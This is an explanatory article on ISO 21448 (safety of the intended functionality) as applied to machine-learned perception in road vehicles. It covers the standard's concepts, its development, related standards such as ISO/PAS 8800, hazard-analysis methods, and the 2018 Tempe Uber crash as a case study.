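# ISO 21448 and the safety of the intended functionality for machine-learned perception in road vehicles

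## Hazards without faults and the scope of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization about hazards that a road vehicle causes while nothing in it is broken. It matters most for functions that observe the road through cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and then brake or steer by themselves. Many of these functions recognise objects by machine learning, in which engineers train a program on example data instead of writing its rules by hand.

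Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it predicts a collision, is one such function, and ISO (2022) uses it as an example. Suppose a car's AEB mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The driver behind may have no time to react. A mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find no part to replace, because the camera delivers a clean image, the processor runs the program as written, and the brakes apply the force that the program commands. Other cars of the same model would probably brake for the same sign.

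### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Car makers deal with broken parts and programming errors under ISO 26262, an older series of functional safety standards. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) give its definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element of the vehicle to fail. A corroded connector and a software bug both fit that definition. The misread sign does not fit easily, because the detector is in its normal condition but is not good enough at telling signs from cars.

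ISO calls this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The "intended functionality" is the function as the developers specified it for the whole vehicle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. The definition therefore allows some false braking, but somebody has to decide how much.

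Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. A specification insufficiency is a wrong or incomplete specification. ISO's examples include an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its following distance was incompletely specified, and an uncommon road sign that was left out of the specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. The AEB in the example could have either kind. It has a specification insufficiency if its developers never considered that a roadside sign can resemble a vehicle. If they did consider this and the detector still confuses the two, the insufficiency is one of performance. The distinction is somewhat less clear for a learned detector because its training images partly serve as its specification, so a type of sign missing from them could count as either kind.

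According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it, so measures against a function that is hazardous as designed have to come from elsewhere. ISO concedes that these hazards could also be read as systematic faults, meaning design errors present in every copy of a product, which ISO 26262 already covers. The distinction depends largely on ISO's definition of intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology in use. On that definition, a detector that sometimes confuses signs with cars is behaving as intended when it does so. Without the allowance for inherent limits, one could describe the false braking as a departure from a specification to brake only for real obstacles, and therefore as a fault.

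### What the standard covers and leaves out

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers functions whose safety depends on situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around the vehicle, when that awareness comes from complex sensors and processing algorithms. ISO names emergency intervention systems and systems at automation levels 1 to 5 in particular. The scope also includes driver misuse that a manufacturer can foresee, as well as remote operators and back offices that can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard. In a table that sorts the causes of hazardous events among existing standards, ISO lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately and assigns them to ISO 21448.

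The following are outside it:

- faults that the ISO 26262 series covers;
- cybersecurity threats, which belong to ISO/SAE 21434;
- hazards that come directly from the sensor technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam;
- electric shock, fire, smoke and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality itself causes them;
- feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use;
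- functions of existing systems for which engineers have well-established and trusted verification and validation methods, such as airbags and dynamic stability control.

Unlike the other exclusions, the exclusion of airbags and stability control depends on how well engineers know how to test a function. An airbag controller can presumably misjudge an impact even when no part is broken, but manufacturers have methods they trust for checking this. Few engineers would say they have such methods for a learned detector.

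### Concepts behind the analysis

The sense-plan-act model divides a driving function into three stages. In an AEB system, the sensors and the detector handle sensing by turning raw signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planning algorithm then predicts whether the car will hit one of them and decides whether to brake, and the brake system carries out the decision. ISO 21448 has separate subclauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, and another for verifying the integrated system. The division helps engineers locate an insufficiency. In the road-sign example, the planner and the brakes respond correctly to a false report, so the insufficiency is entirely in sensing, the stage that includes learned perception.

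The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving function is supposed to work. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, gives the type of road, the weather and traffic events as examples. ISO adds system conditions, such as vehicle speed and the capabilities of the computing hardware and sensors. It also notes that "designed" in this term means "specified", so the ODD is whatever the developers wrote down, and the vehicle may still meet conditions they forgot. Developers have to consider the ODD's boundaries in testing and extend their search for hazards beyond them.

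ISO takes its levels of driving automation from SAE J3016, a taxonomy by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the driver and the system share control of steering and speed, and at Level 2 the system controls both while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. A Level 3 system also monitors the road, but a user must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system handles its own fallback within a limited ODD, and at Level 5 the ODD has no limit. The levels matter for SOTIF because an attentive driver can catch perception errors up to Level 2, but from Level 3 the driver is no longer watching. AEB intervenes only briefly and is in scope as an emergency intervention system, whatever the car's level of automation.

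Hazard analysis rates what can go wrong by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard can do harm) and controllability (how well the driver or others can still prevent the harm). ISO 26262 has such a procedure for failures of electrical and electronic systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which discusses the 2019 specification that preceded ISO 21448, describes the SOTIF version as covering a wider range of causes, including inadequate performance, poor situational awareness, foreseeable misuse and flaws in the interface between driver and machine. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the 2022 text screens hazardous behaviours (vehicle behaviours that can lead to harm) mainly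 by controllability and severity. Engineers drop a hazardous behaviour only if each hazard it creates is either generally controllable or generally harmless. Unintended braking stays in the analysis because a collision from behind is neither. Engineers cannot dismiss a hazardous behaviour at this stage merely because they expect it to be uncommon.

### The loop from Clause 5 to Clause 13

Nine clauses describe the work itself, and developers go round them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

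In Clause 5, developers turn an idea for a function into a specification and a design. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error analysis for automated driving with artificial intelligence, lists the main outputs as the ODD, the use cases, the driving policy (the rules for which manoeuvres are acceptable) and the system design.

In Clause 6, engineers use that specification to identify hazards, evaluate their risk and set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after all safety measures (the residual risk). For the AEB, they would list unintended braking and the hazards that follow from it, such as rear-end collisions and occupants falling, and set a limit, perhaps a maximum number of incidents per hour.

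In Clause 7, engineers use the design and the list of hazards to search for the causes of those hazards. They look for functional insufficiencies, the triggering conditions that activate them, and foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario, such as whatever made the road sign look like a car. The engineers then estimate how likely the resulting hazards are and compare the risk with the criteria from Clause 6. They list the insufficiencies and triggering conditions they found and decide whether the risk looks acceptable. If it does, the work moves on to Clause 9.

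If it does not, the developers modify the function under Clause 8. They may improve a component or restrict what the function does. The changed specification goes back into Clause 5, and the analysis starts again.

Under Clause 9, developers use the acceptance criteria and the findings so far to define a verification and validation strategy. The strategy lists the test methods and the validation targets, which are values such as a test distance without hazardous behaviour. Developers also have to show that these methods and targets can demonstrate compliance with the criteria.

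Clauses 10 and 11 cover testing. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but must show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Under Clause 10, developers use the known hazardous scenarios to verify each stage of the function and the function as a whole, and they evaluate the residual risk from those scenarios. Under Clause 11, they follow the same strategy and test vehicles in real traffic, often in long-term fleet tests, to estimate the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified. They add any new hazardous scenarios they find to the known ones.

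Under Clause 12, the developers review all the documents from this work and construct an argument that they have achieved SOTIF. This argument is the basis for a recommendation on release. Under Clause 13, they define a process for monitoring the released function in the field. Monitoring should show, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate, and the problems it uncovers go back into the loop.

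*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, predates the final standard. Its simplified diagram of this loop shows three points at which the process can return to functional modification: after the analysis of causes, after the verification of known scenarios and after the validation for unknown ones. With learned perception, each return can require extensive retesting, because retraining a detector to ignore a certain sign may also change how it responds to other objects and invalidate earlier test results.

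### Which parts are normative

A standard's normative text contains the requirements a company must meet to claim conformity, and its informative text offers guidance. Betschinske and colleagues count nine normative clauses in ISO 21448, Clauses 5 to 13, and leave out Clauses 1 to 4 as introductory. ISO marks all four annexes as informative. Based on the page numbers in ISO's contents list, the nine clauses fill 37 pages and the annexes about 120.

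Much of the concrete guidance in ISO 21448 is in its informative annexes. Clause 6 names unintended braking by an AEB system as a hazardous behaviour, but the calculation that turns accident statistics into a tolerable rate of such braking, and then into a test distance, is in Annex C. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the normative clauses with a different calculation if it can justify the choice. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so the text may change.

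### Borderline cases

Sensors are where the line between a fault and an insufficiency gets thin. Possenti and colleagues sort the ways in which cameras, lidars and radars come to deliver bad data into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software, and "synergistic" combinations of these. They then relate the categories to the two standards. (They call all five "faults", which is broader than ISO's usage.)

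When the amplifier for weak echoes in a radar receiver degrades and loses gain, the radar detects less. Possenti and colleagues class this as a random hardware failure under ISO 26262. Fog has a similar effect on a camera or lidar because the droplets scatter light, which reduces contrast and range. The sensor has no fault, but the fog exposes a limit in its performance, so this case falls under ISO 21448. An AEB system might brake too late in both situations, and the driver could hardly tell them apart, but the classification depends only on the root cause. ISO 21448 also covers radar echoes that bounce off roadside structures. These can create a ghost target, an obstacle that is not there, and cause the same false braking as the misread sign.

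A cracked camera lens that lets in moisture falls under both standards. The crack is a fault and the condensation comes from outside, but the image distortion depends on how the two interact, so a team that analysed each alone could miss it. Possenti and colleagues add that such combinations may resemble ordinary variation in the scene and may not be detected by diagnostic software built to find single faults. This is plausible, though they derived the combinations by combining single faults and illustrated them with simulated damage to recorded sensor data. They call their whole mapping indicative and say that a sensor that loses its calibration with age could fall under either standard.

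The taxonomy omits errors made by the learned detector itself. Its software category covers only the sensor's own processing, before any artificial intelligence interprets the data. The road sign on the highway does not fit the taxonomy because the camera's image of the sign was clean.

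## How the standard developed and why machine learning was placed in it

In 2022, ISO added a separate entry for learned algorithms to the standard's table of hazard causes. The two earlier versions, a 2019 specification and a 2021 draft, have no such entry.

### From specification to standard

ISO published the first version, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard. ISO intended it for emergency intervention systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, but ISO warned that additional measures might be necessary.

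In January 2021, ISO circulated a draft of the full standard, and its members had until 14 April to vote on it. The draft already covered Levels 1 to 5 and had a clause on the time after release. ISO published the final text on 30 June 2022. At 181 pages, it is more than three times as long as the 2019 specification, which ISO has since withdrawn.

In the foreword, ISO lists four main changes since 2019:

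- a wider scope, which takes in all levels of driving automation;
- reworked and expanded clauses and annexes, with additional guidance;
- reworked definitions, in particular to clarify the hazard model (the account of how an insufficiency leads to harm);
- a new Clause 13 on the operation phase, when end users have the function.

The new definitions give more weight to specification. In 2019, ISO's table of hazard causes listed performance limitations and insufficient situational awareness. The 2022 scope explicitly includes insufficiencies of specification for both the whole vehicle and its electronic parts. ISO also replaced the term "triggering event" with "triggering condition".

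In 2019, Clause 6 ended with the specification of a validation target, but since 2022 it has ended with acceptance criteria for the residual risk. ISO does not single out this change in the foreword. Developers now decide how much risk is tolerable before they decide which test result would show that the risk is within that limit.

The 2019 text covered work only up to the decision to release the function. Clause 13 extends that work into the years when customers drive the car. This matters for a learned detector because its developers cannot list in advance everything it will encounter on the road.

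ISO registered a project for a second edition on 14 October 2025 under Working Group 8, its functional safety group. The latest recorded step is a working-draft study, which ISO started on 3 July 2026. Several rounds of comments and voting normally follow this early stage. The project's listed scope is still the 2022 scope, so there is no sign yet that the treatment of machine learning will change. The 2022 edition remains the current standard until the new one is published.

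### A function without a complete specification

Under ISO 26262, software engineers break vehicle-level safety requirements down into an architecture and then into a specification for each software unit. They write the code and test it against the specification at each level. The aim is to keep the vehicle from departing from its intended function, which ISO assumes is safe.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how this procedure applies when one of the units is a trained model. Following Spanfelner and colleagues, they noted that the procedure depends on a complete specification of each component's behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can write a general requirement ("identify pedestrians"), trace it to the hazard of hitting someone, and specify what data to collect. But they cannot describe every image that should count as showing a pedestrian,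 so they use a training set instead, which is necessarily incomplete. Training does not verify the model either, because it fits the model to that same set.

More effort would probably not close this gap. Salay and colleagues suggest that perception may be inherently unspecifiable, because "pedestrian" is a human category and people seem to need examples as well as rules to apply such categories. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, if they assume that no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, they can discard any detection of a taller one, but this rule would not stop the system from mistaking a shrub of ordinary human height for a pedestrian.

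A trained model also has an error rate, which its developers can estimate and which they accept when they release it. The AEB's misreading of the road sign may be one of the errors they expected, in which case an engineer who follows ISO 26262 would find no departure from the design.

### What the early analyses counted

Salay and colleagues also reviewed the software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units, and sorted these 34 by whether engineers could use them on a trained model.

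Engineers can use some of the 34 techniques unchanged. They can test a detector at boundary values without knowing how it works inside, and they can inject faults into a neural network by breaking links or randomly changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read a program step by step, which they cannot do directly with a neural network because its weights are hard to interpret. About 40% of the techniques (roughly 14) do not apply at all, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a trained model.

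ISO 26262 recommends techniques according to a component's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. Salay and colleagues found that the highly recommended techniques that engineers could apply unchanged to a trained model were mostly for the lower levels. Engineers would therefore have the fewest usable techniques for the models that pose the greatest risk.

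The 40% figure is limited evidence because it reflects one team's judgement about the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Some of the inapplicable techniques also guard against mistakes that nobody can make in a trained model, so losing the rule on variable names, for example, does not make a detector more dangerous. The missing specification is a more serious problem, because even a technique that still applies unchanged, such as boundary testing, requires someone to know the correct output.

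For this count, Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers use machine learning only inside single units. They advised against encouraging end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because they have no stable internal units for an assessor to examine. These networks would probably cause difficulties under ISO 21448 too, because engineers could not verify sensing, planning and actuation separately.

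### The case for adapting ISO 26262 instead

Salay and colleagues nevertheless proposed changing ISO 26262 rather than placing machine learning in a different standard. In their view, a flaw in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network is a fault, although of a kind that conventional software does not have. Like most software faults, it causes an incorrect output for some input, so engineers could analyse the resulting failures with the methods they already use. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), assessed each requirement in Part 6 for supervised learning (training on labelled examples), adapted it where necessary and proposed new requirements for the gaps.

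Two of the 2017 proposals point towards SOTIF. Salay and colleagues wanted to broaden the definition of hazard to include harm from the interaction between driver and vehicle when nothing malfunctions. They also wanted ISO to relax the requirement for a complete specification of perception. For some of their recommendations, they referred readers to a forthcoming document on sensors and perception, which became ISO/PAS 21448.

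ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, so it could have kept learned perception under ISO 26262. It treats these insufficiencies separately because they require different measures. The distinction makes sense for learned perception because engineers can find and remove a programming error, but they can usually only make a detector's errors less frequent. They must then decide how many errors are tolerable and show by testing that the detector stays below that number, and ISO 21448 provides a process for both.

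### How the passages on machine learning changed

| | 2019 specification | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | inability to comprehend a situation "also includes" functions with machine learning | the listed causes also apply to machine learning | the listed causes are relevant "in particular" to machine learning |
| Table of hazard causes | no entry for AI | no entry for AI | functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms |
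| Annex | Annex G, two pages on off-line training | Annex D.2, about six pages on machine learning | Annex D.2 |

The 2019 introduction mentioned machine learning only as an addition to one kind of limitation. In 2022, ISO associated it with three causes of hazardous behaviour: failure to perceive the environment correctly, lack of robustness to varying inputs and conditions, and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms.

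Annex G of the 2019 specification covers off-line training, in which developers finish training the model before installing it in the car. In the annex's example process, developers collect data on test tracks, in simulation and on public roads. People then label the features the model should learn, such as road boundaries and motorcycles, and others may check the labels. The developers train the model and test it on the training data against limits for false positives (detections of objects that are not there) and false negatives (missed objects). If the model fails, they collect more data or change the training.

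ISO warns that passing this test may not be enough, because the model may have learned coincidental correlations instead of essential features. For instance, if every motorcycle in the training data appeared in daylight, a model could score well and still miss motorcycles at night. ISO suggests a second test on data that developers have collected and labelled separately. It also recommends a systematic search for sources of bias in the process, including the choice of vehicles, drivers, routes and driving conditions. A separate data set helps only if it differs from the first in the right ways. If it also lacks motorcycles at night, the second test will not reveal the problem.

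The annex partly uses the language of ISO 26262. It describes training as a possible source of systematic faults and suggests that developers use the ISO 26262 rules for software tools to justify their training tools. Those rules cover tools whose wrong output could introduce an error into a product or keep engineers from detecting one. In 2019, ISO thus treated a model's poor interpretation of a situation as a SOTIF problem but discussed mistakes in its training largely as faults. The 2022 table assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 alone.

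The 2022 standard still leaves machine learning to its annexes, and none of the headings in Clauses 5 to 13 mentions it. Manufacturers therefore have to work out how the general requirements apply to a trained model, relying mainly on informative guidance.

### Components without an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by combining the severity, exposure and controllability of a hazard that a malfunction could cause. If the combined risk is low, they label the hazard QM instead, which means that ordinary quality management is sufficient and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements for it.

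A component with this label can still affect safety, though some engineers take the label to mean that it cannot. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, a Level 2 function. The function may operate only within its operational design domain (ODD), for example on divided highways with clear lane markings. A learned perception module checks whether these conditions hold. If it wrongly indicates that they do, even with no part of the car malfunctioning, the function may switch on and the driver may let go of the wheel on a road that still requires manual steering.

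Abbaspour and colleagues analysed this unintended activation under both standards. They rated it QM under ISO 26262. In the SOTIF analysis, they rated the hazard S2 for severity (severe injuries that people will probably survive) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable). Because neither rating is zero, the hazard stays in the SOTIF process, and engineers have to assess the residual risk.

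The difference comes partly from exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues attribute the QM rating to the driver remaining responsible, but in their table of integrity levels, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is low or very low. At medium exposure, the same hazard would get ASIL A. In the SOTIF screening, engineers do not discount hazards for being rare, so this one remains. Even a hazard with S1 and C1, the lowest ratings above zero, needs a SOTIF assessment, although it is QM at every level of exposure.

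A higher rating would not have solved the problem either, because better code reviews or backup processors would not enable the module to recognise an unsuitable road. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the car use several sensing methods to confirm that it is within the ODD. In their example, they assumed, rather than calculated, that the residual risk was above the acceptance criterion. The example therefore shows that engineers need to analyse QM components for SOTIF, but not how often these components create an unacceptable risk.

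### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO started work on a separate document for artificial intelligence on 10 September 2021, about nine months before it published ISO 21448. It gave the project to a different group, Working Group 14, which specialises in safety and AI. ISO published the result in 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*.

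ISO/PAS 8800 draws on both older standards. Developers use adapted clauses of ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions of an AI system, and an extended version of the concepts in ISO 21448 to deal with its functional insufficiencies. Learned perception therefore falls only partly under SOTIF, since a bug in the program that runs the network still falls under ISO 26262.

The main addition is detail about the AI system itself, including a causal model of AI errors, a method for deriving safety requirements for the model, a safety life cycle, and guidance on testing, safety analysis and retraining after release. ISO devotes about 16 pages to data sets alone, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance, whereas Annex G of 2019 covered the whole training process in two pages. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee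 an acceptably low risk. Developers instead get principles for building an assurance argument (a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe) for their own project.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI used for purposes other than situational awareness. For example, it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not. It does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers have to do that for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard.

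One such standard is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), a Technical Specification that replaced a 2020 technical report. It comes from a third group, ISO's Working Group 13, and covers only systems at Levels 3 and 4. Developers use it to build the safety case for a complete automated driving system, including risk acceptance criteria, design, validation and operation. It also covers matters outside the driving system, such as instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

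For the AEB that brakes for a road sign, engineers could use ISO 21448 to identify unintended braking as a hazardous behaviour and set an acceptance criterion for it. They would then use ISO/PAS 8800 to turn that criterion into requirements for the detector and its data, perhaps a limit on false detections and a minimum number of roadside signs in the training set. The test results would go back into the SOTIF argument for the whole function. The engineers would use ISO 26262 to guard against faults in the camera, the processor and the code. ISO/TS 5083 does not apply, because AEB is not a Level 3 or 4 system. If the company used the same detector in a Level 4 robotaxi, ISO/TS 5083 would apply, and the company would also need a safety case for the complete driving system.

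This arrangement is likely to change. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. In June 2026, Working Group 14 began two further projects, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and the other on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first part of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full International Standards numbered 8800. ISO plans for Part 1 to define the vocabulary and concepts, Part 2 to set general requirements that apply to any type of AI, and later parts to set detailed requirements for machine learning.

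## How a triggering condition leads to a hazardous event

A detector that can mistake a road sign for a car does no harm until its vehicle meets such a sign. Even then it usually does no harm, because several other things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt. In 2019, ISO modelled the hazardous event as this sequence, which engineers can interrupt at several points.

### The links of the chain

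The first two links are the detector's functional insufficiency and the triggering condition, here the sign, and neither has an effect without the other. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), bad weather or a poor reflection causes errors in the car's model of its surroundings only if the perception system has a corresponding insufficiency. Engineers can therefore break the chain by improving the detector or by keeping the function from operating where the condition occurs.

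A wrong detection becomes hazardous behaviour only if the rest of the system acts on it. For example, if the planner waits for radar to confirm a falsely detected car, the automatic emergency braking may never activate. ISO gives particular attention to wrong outputs that a subsystem reports with high confidence, because the system may already be designed to ignore low-confidence ones.

In 2019, ISO defined a hazardous event as a hazard combined with a specific operational situation. Sudden braking becomes a hazardous event when another vehicle is close behind, whereas on an empty road it will not cause a rear-end collision. An AEB developer cannot control the traffic behind the car but can find out how often a vehicle follows closely.

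The driver behind may still brake in time. If not, the harm depends largely on the speed of impact. Limiting how hard the AEB may brake gives that driver more time to react and makes any collision less severe. ISO treats such a limit as part of the intended behaviour, while a fault in the software that enforces it falls under other standards, such as ISO 26262. Driver misuse can also contribute to the hazardous event, for example when a driver who is supposed to supervise the system looks away.

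One can write the chain as a product:

collision rate = f × p(braking) × p(follower) × p(no escape)

Here f is how often the car meets the triggering condition, and the other terms are the probabilities that it brakes, that a vehicle is close behind, and that the driver of that vehicle cannot avoid a collision. Suppose the car passes a confusing sign once every 100 hours and brakes at one in 1,000 of these signs. If a vehicle is close behind in one in five of those cases, and its driver cannot avoid a collision in one in ten of them, the result is one collision in five million hours. Each probability must be estimated under the conditions in which the earlier events occur. Fog that confuses a camera also makes it harder for the driver behind to see the car braking, so the probability that this driver cannot avoid a collision would be too low if it were measured in clear weather.

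In 2019, ISO set two conditions for accepting a triggering event without changing the function. The probability of a hazardous event had to be below the validation target, and no scenario could be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the AEB brake excessively. It might hardly affect the fleet's average probability of a hazardous event, but someone who drives past it on the way to work would face the hazard every day.

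### Searching in two directions

Under Clause 7 of the 2019 specification, engineers can look for triggering events by starting from a known limitation of a component and searching for scenarios that expose it. They can also start from environmental conditions and foreseeable misuse and ask which limitations these would reveal.

Two of ISO's design examples show that an engineer can start from either an insufficiency or a triggering condition and look for the other. In the first, an algorithm discards any pedestrian who moves implausibly fast. An engineer who knows this rule can look for people who might break it, and would find that the algorithm recognises a person on a skateboard but then rejects the detection. In the second, an engineer might start with the optical illusions that some towns paint on roads to slow drivers down, such as a picture of a child running into the street. A camera-based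 detector could report a real child. The insufficiency is that the detector judges by appearance and does not check whether the object stands up from the road.

For the search that starts from conditions, an annex to ISO's 2019 specification lists factors in eight groups, including climate, time of day, road shape and roadside objects. Choosing one entry from each group gives about 22 million combinations, although many make little sense. ISO says the list is not comprehensive. For example, it does not include the heavy woollen coat that ISO mentions elsewhere as a problem for ultrasonic sensors.

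Engineers who start from limitations cannot look for the effects of one they do not know about, and those who start from a list of triggering conditions can miss conditions that are not on it. Using both approaches helps because an unexpected reaction to a listed condition can reveal a new limitation, which then suggests further conditions.

### Methods of analysis

In 2019, ISO named several methods that can support this work but did not require any of them.

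In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers combine each output of a function with guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. For the detector in an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, "no" could mean a missed pedestrian, and "other than" could mean a sign reported as a car. The engineers then ask what could cause each deviation and how the vehicle would respond.

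CV-HAZOP is a list of computer vision hazards made by applying guide words such as "more" and "less" to everything that affects an image, including the light source, the air, the objects and the camera. "More" light could mean a low sun that saturates the camera, and "less" contrast could mean a pedestrian in dark clothes in front of a dark wall. Engineers can use the list to check whether their test images include such cases.

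In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers describe the vehicle as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They ask when it would be unsafe to give a command, withhold it, mistime it or apply it for the wrong duration. For example, an AEB's brake command is unsafe when the lane ahead is clear. The engineers then look for reasons the controller might give it anyway, such as a false detection. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) uses STPA to identify triggering conditions.

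STPA is also suited to hazards that arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified. ISO gives an example, though not to illustrate STPA, in which several cars follow one another using adaptive cruise control. Each car reacts with a small delay, and the delays can build up along the line until one car cannot brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene.

To build a fault tree, engineers start with an unwanted event and work down to its causes. A rear-end collision after false braking requires false braking, a close follower and a late reaction, so these branches meet at an AND gate. Under the false braking, an OR gate could connect a misread sign and a radar ghost. If the AEB brakes only when camera and radar agree, another AND gate represents that requirement. Multiplying the two error rates at this gate could greatly underestimate how often the errors occur together,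 because a large metal sign could look like a vehicle and also return a strong radar echo.

### A pedestrian behind parked vehicles

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) follows a hypothetical case from the driving situation to the training data. An automated vehicle is passing a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The ODD consists of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction and parking lanes beside them. It includes pedestrians and parked vehicles, so the vehicle is operating where its developers intended.

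The analysis starts with the hazardous behaviour, which is following the lane too fast to brake in time. The hazard is a possible injury to a vulnerable road user. Nolte and colleagues give no speeds, but for illustration, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop before reaching them.

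The engineers then look for the cause, which is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it cannot see. Nolte and colleagues trace this functional insufficiency to a specification that omits the hidden areas in the ODD where a pedestrian may be. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area. The analysis so far is the same whether or not the vehicle uses machine learning.

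To close the gap, the developers add occluded areas to the specification of the world model, the vehicle's internal description of its surroundings. They also require the vehicle to be able to respond to occluded road users. If learned models handle perception and decisions, the gap also affects the definition of the inputs they must deal with. Nolte and colleagues therefore derive the requirement that the training set contain labelled occluded areas.

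An engineer can trace this requirement to the collision it is meant to prevent, but the requirement does not specify how many occluded areas the data set needs, from which angles, or how accurately people must label them. The planner also needs a rule for the vehicle's speed near occluded areas, because labels alone will not make the vehicle slow down. Even with a complete specification, a model trained on such data may still overlook some occluded areas, which would be a performance insufficiency.

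### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found no mechanical defect that could have affected the SUV's performance (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

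The recorded data show the chain of events in the crash almost second by second, although the NTSB did not analyse it in terms of SOTIF.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between static and along the left lane |
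| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the SUV's path |

Whenever the system changed the pedestrian's classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It assumed that unknown objects were static and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move along that lane, but she was walking across the road.

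The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's final report, however, the system could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. In this case it never classified the person as a pedestrian. In SOTIF terms, the unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency and the prediction rules like a specification insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

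The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Afterwards, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. By then, braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

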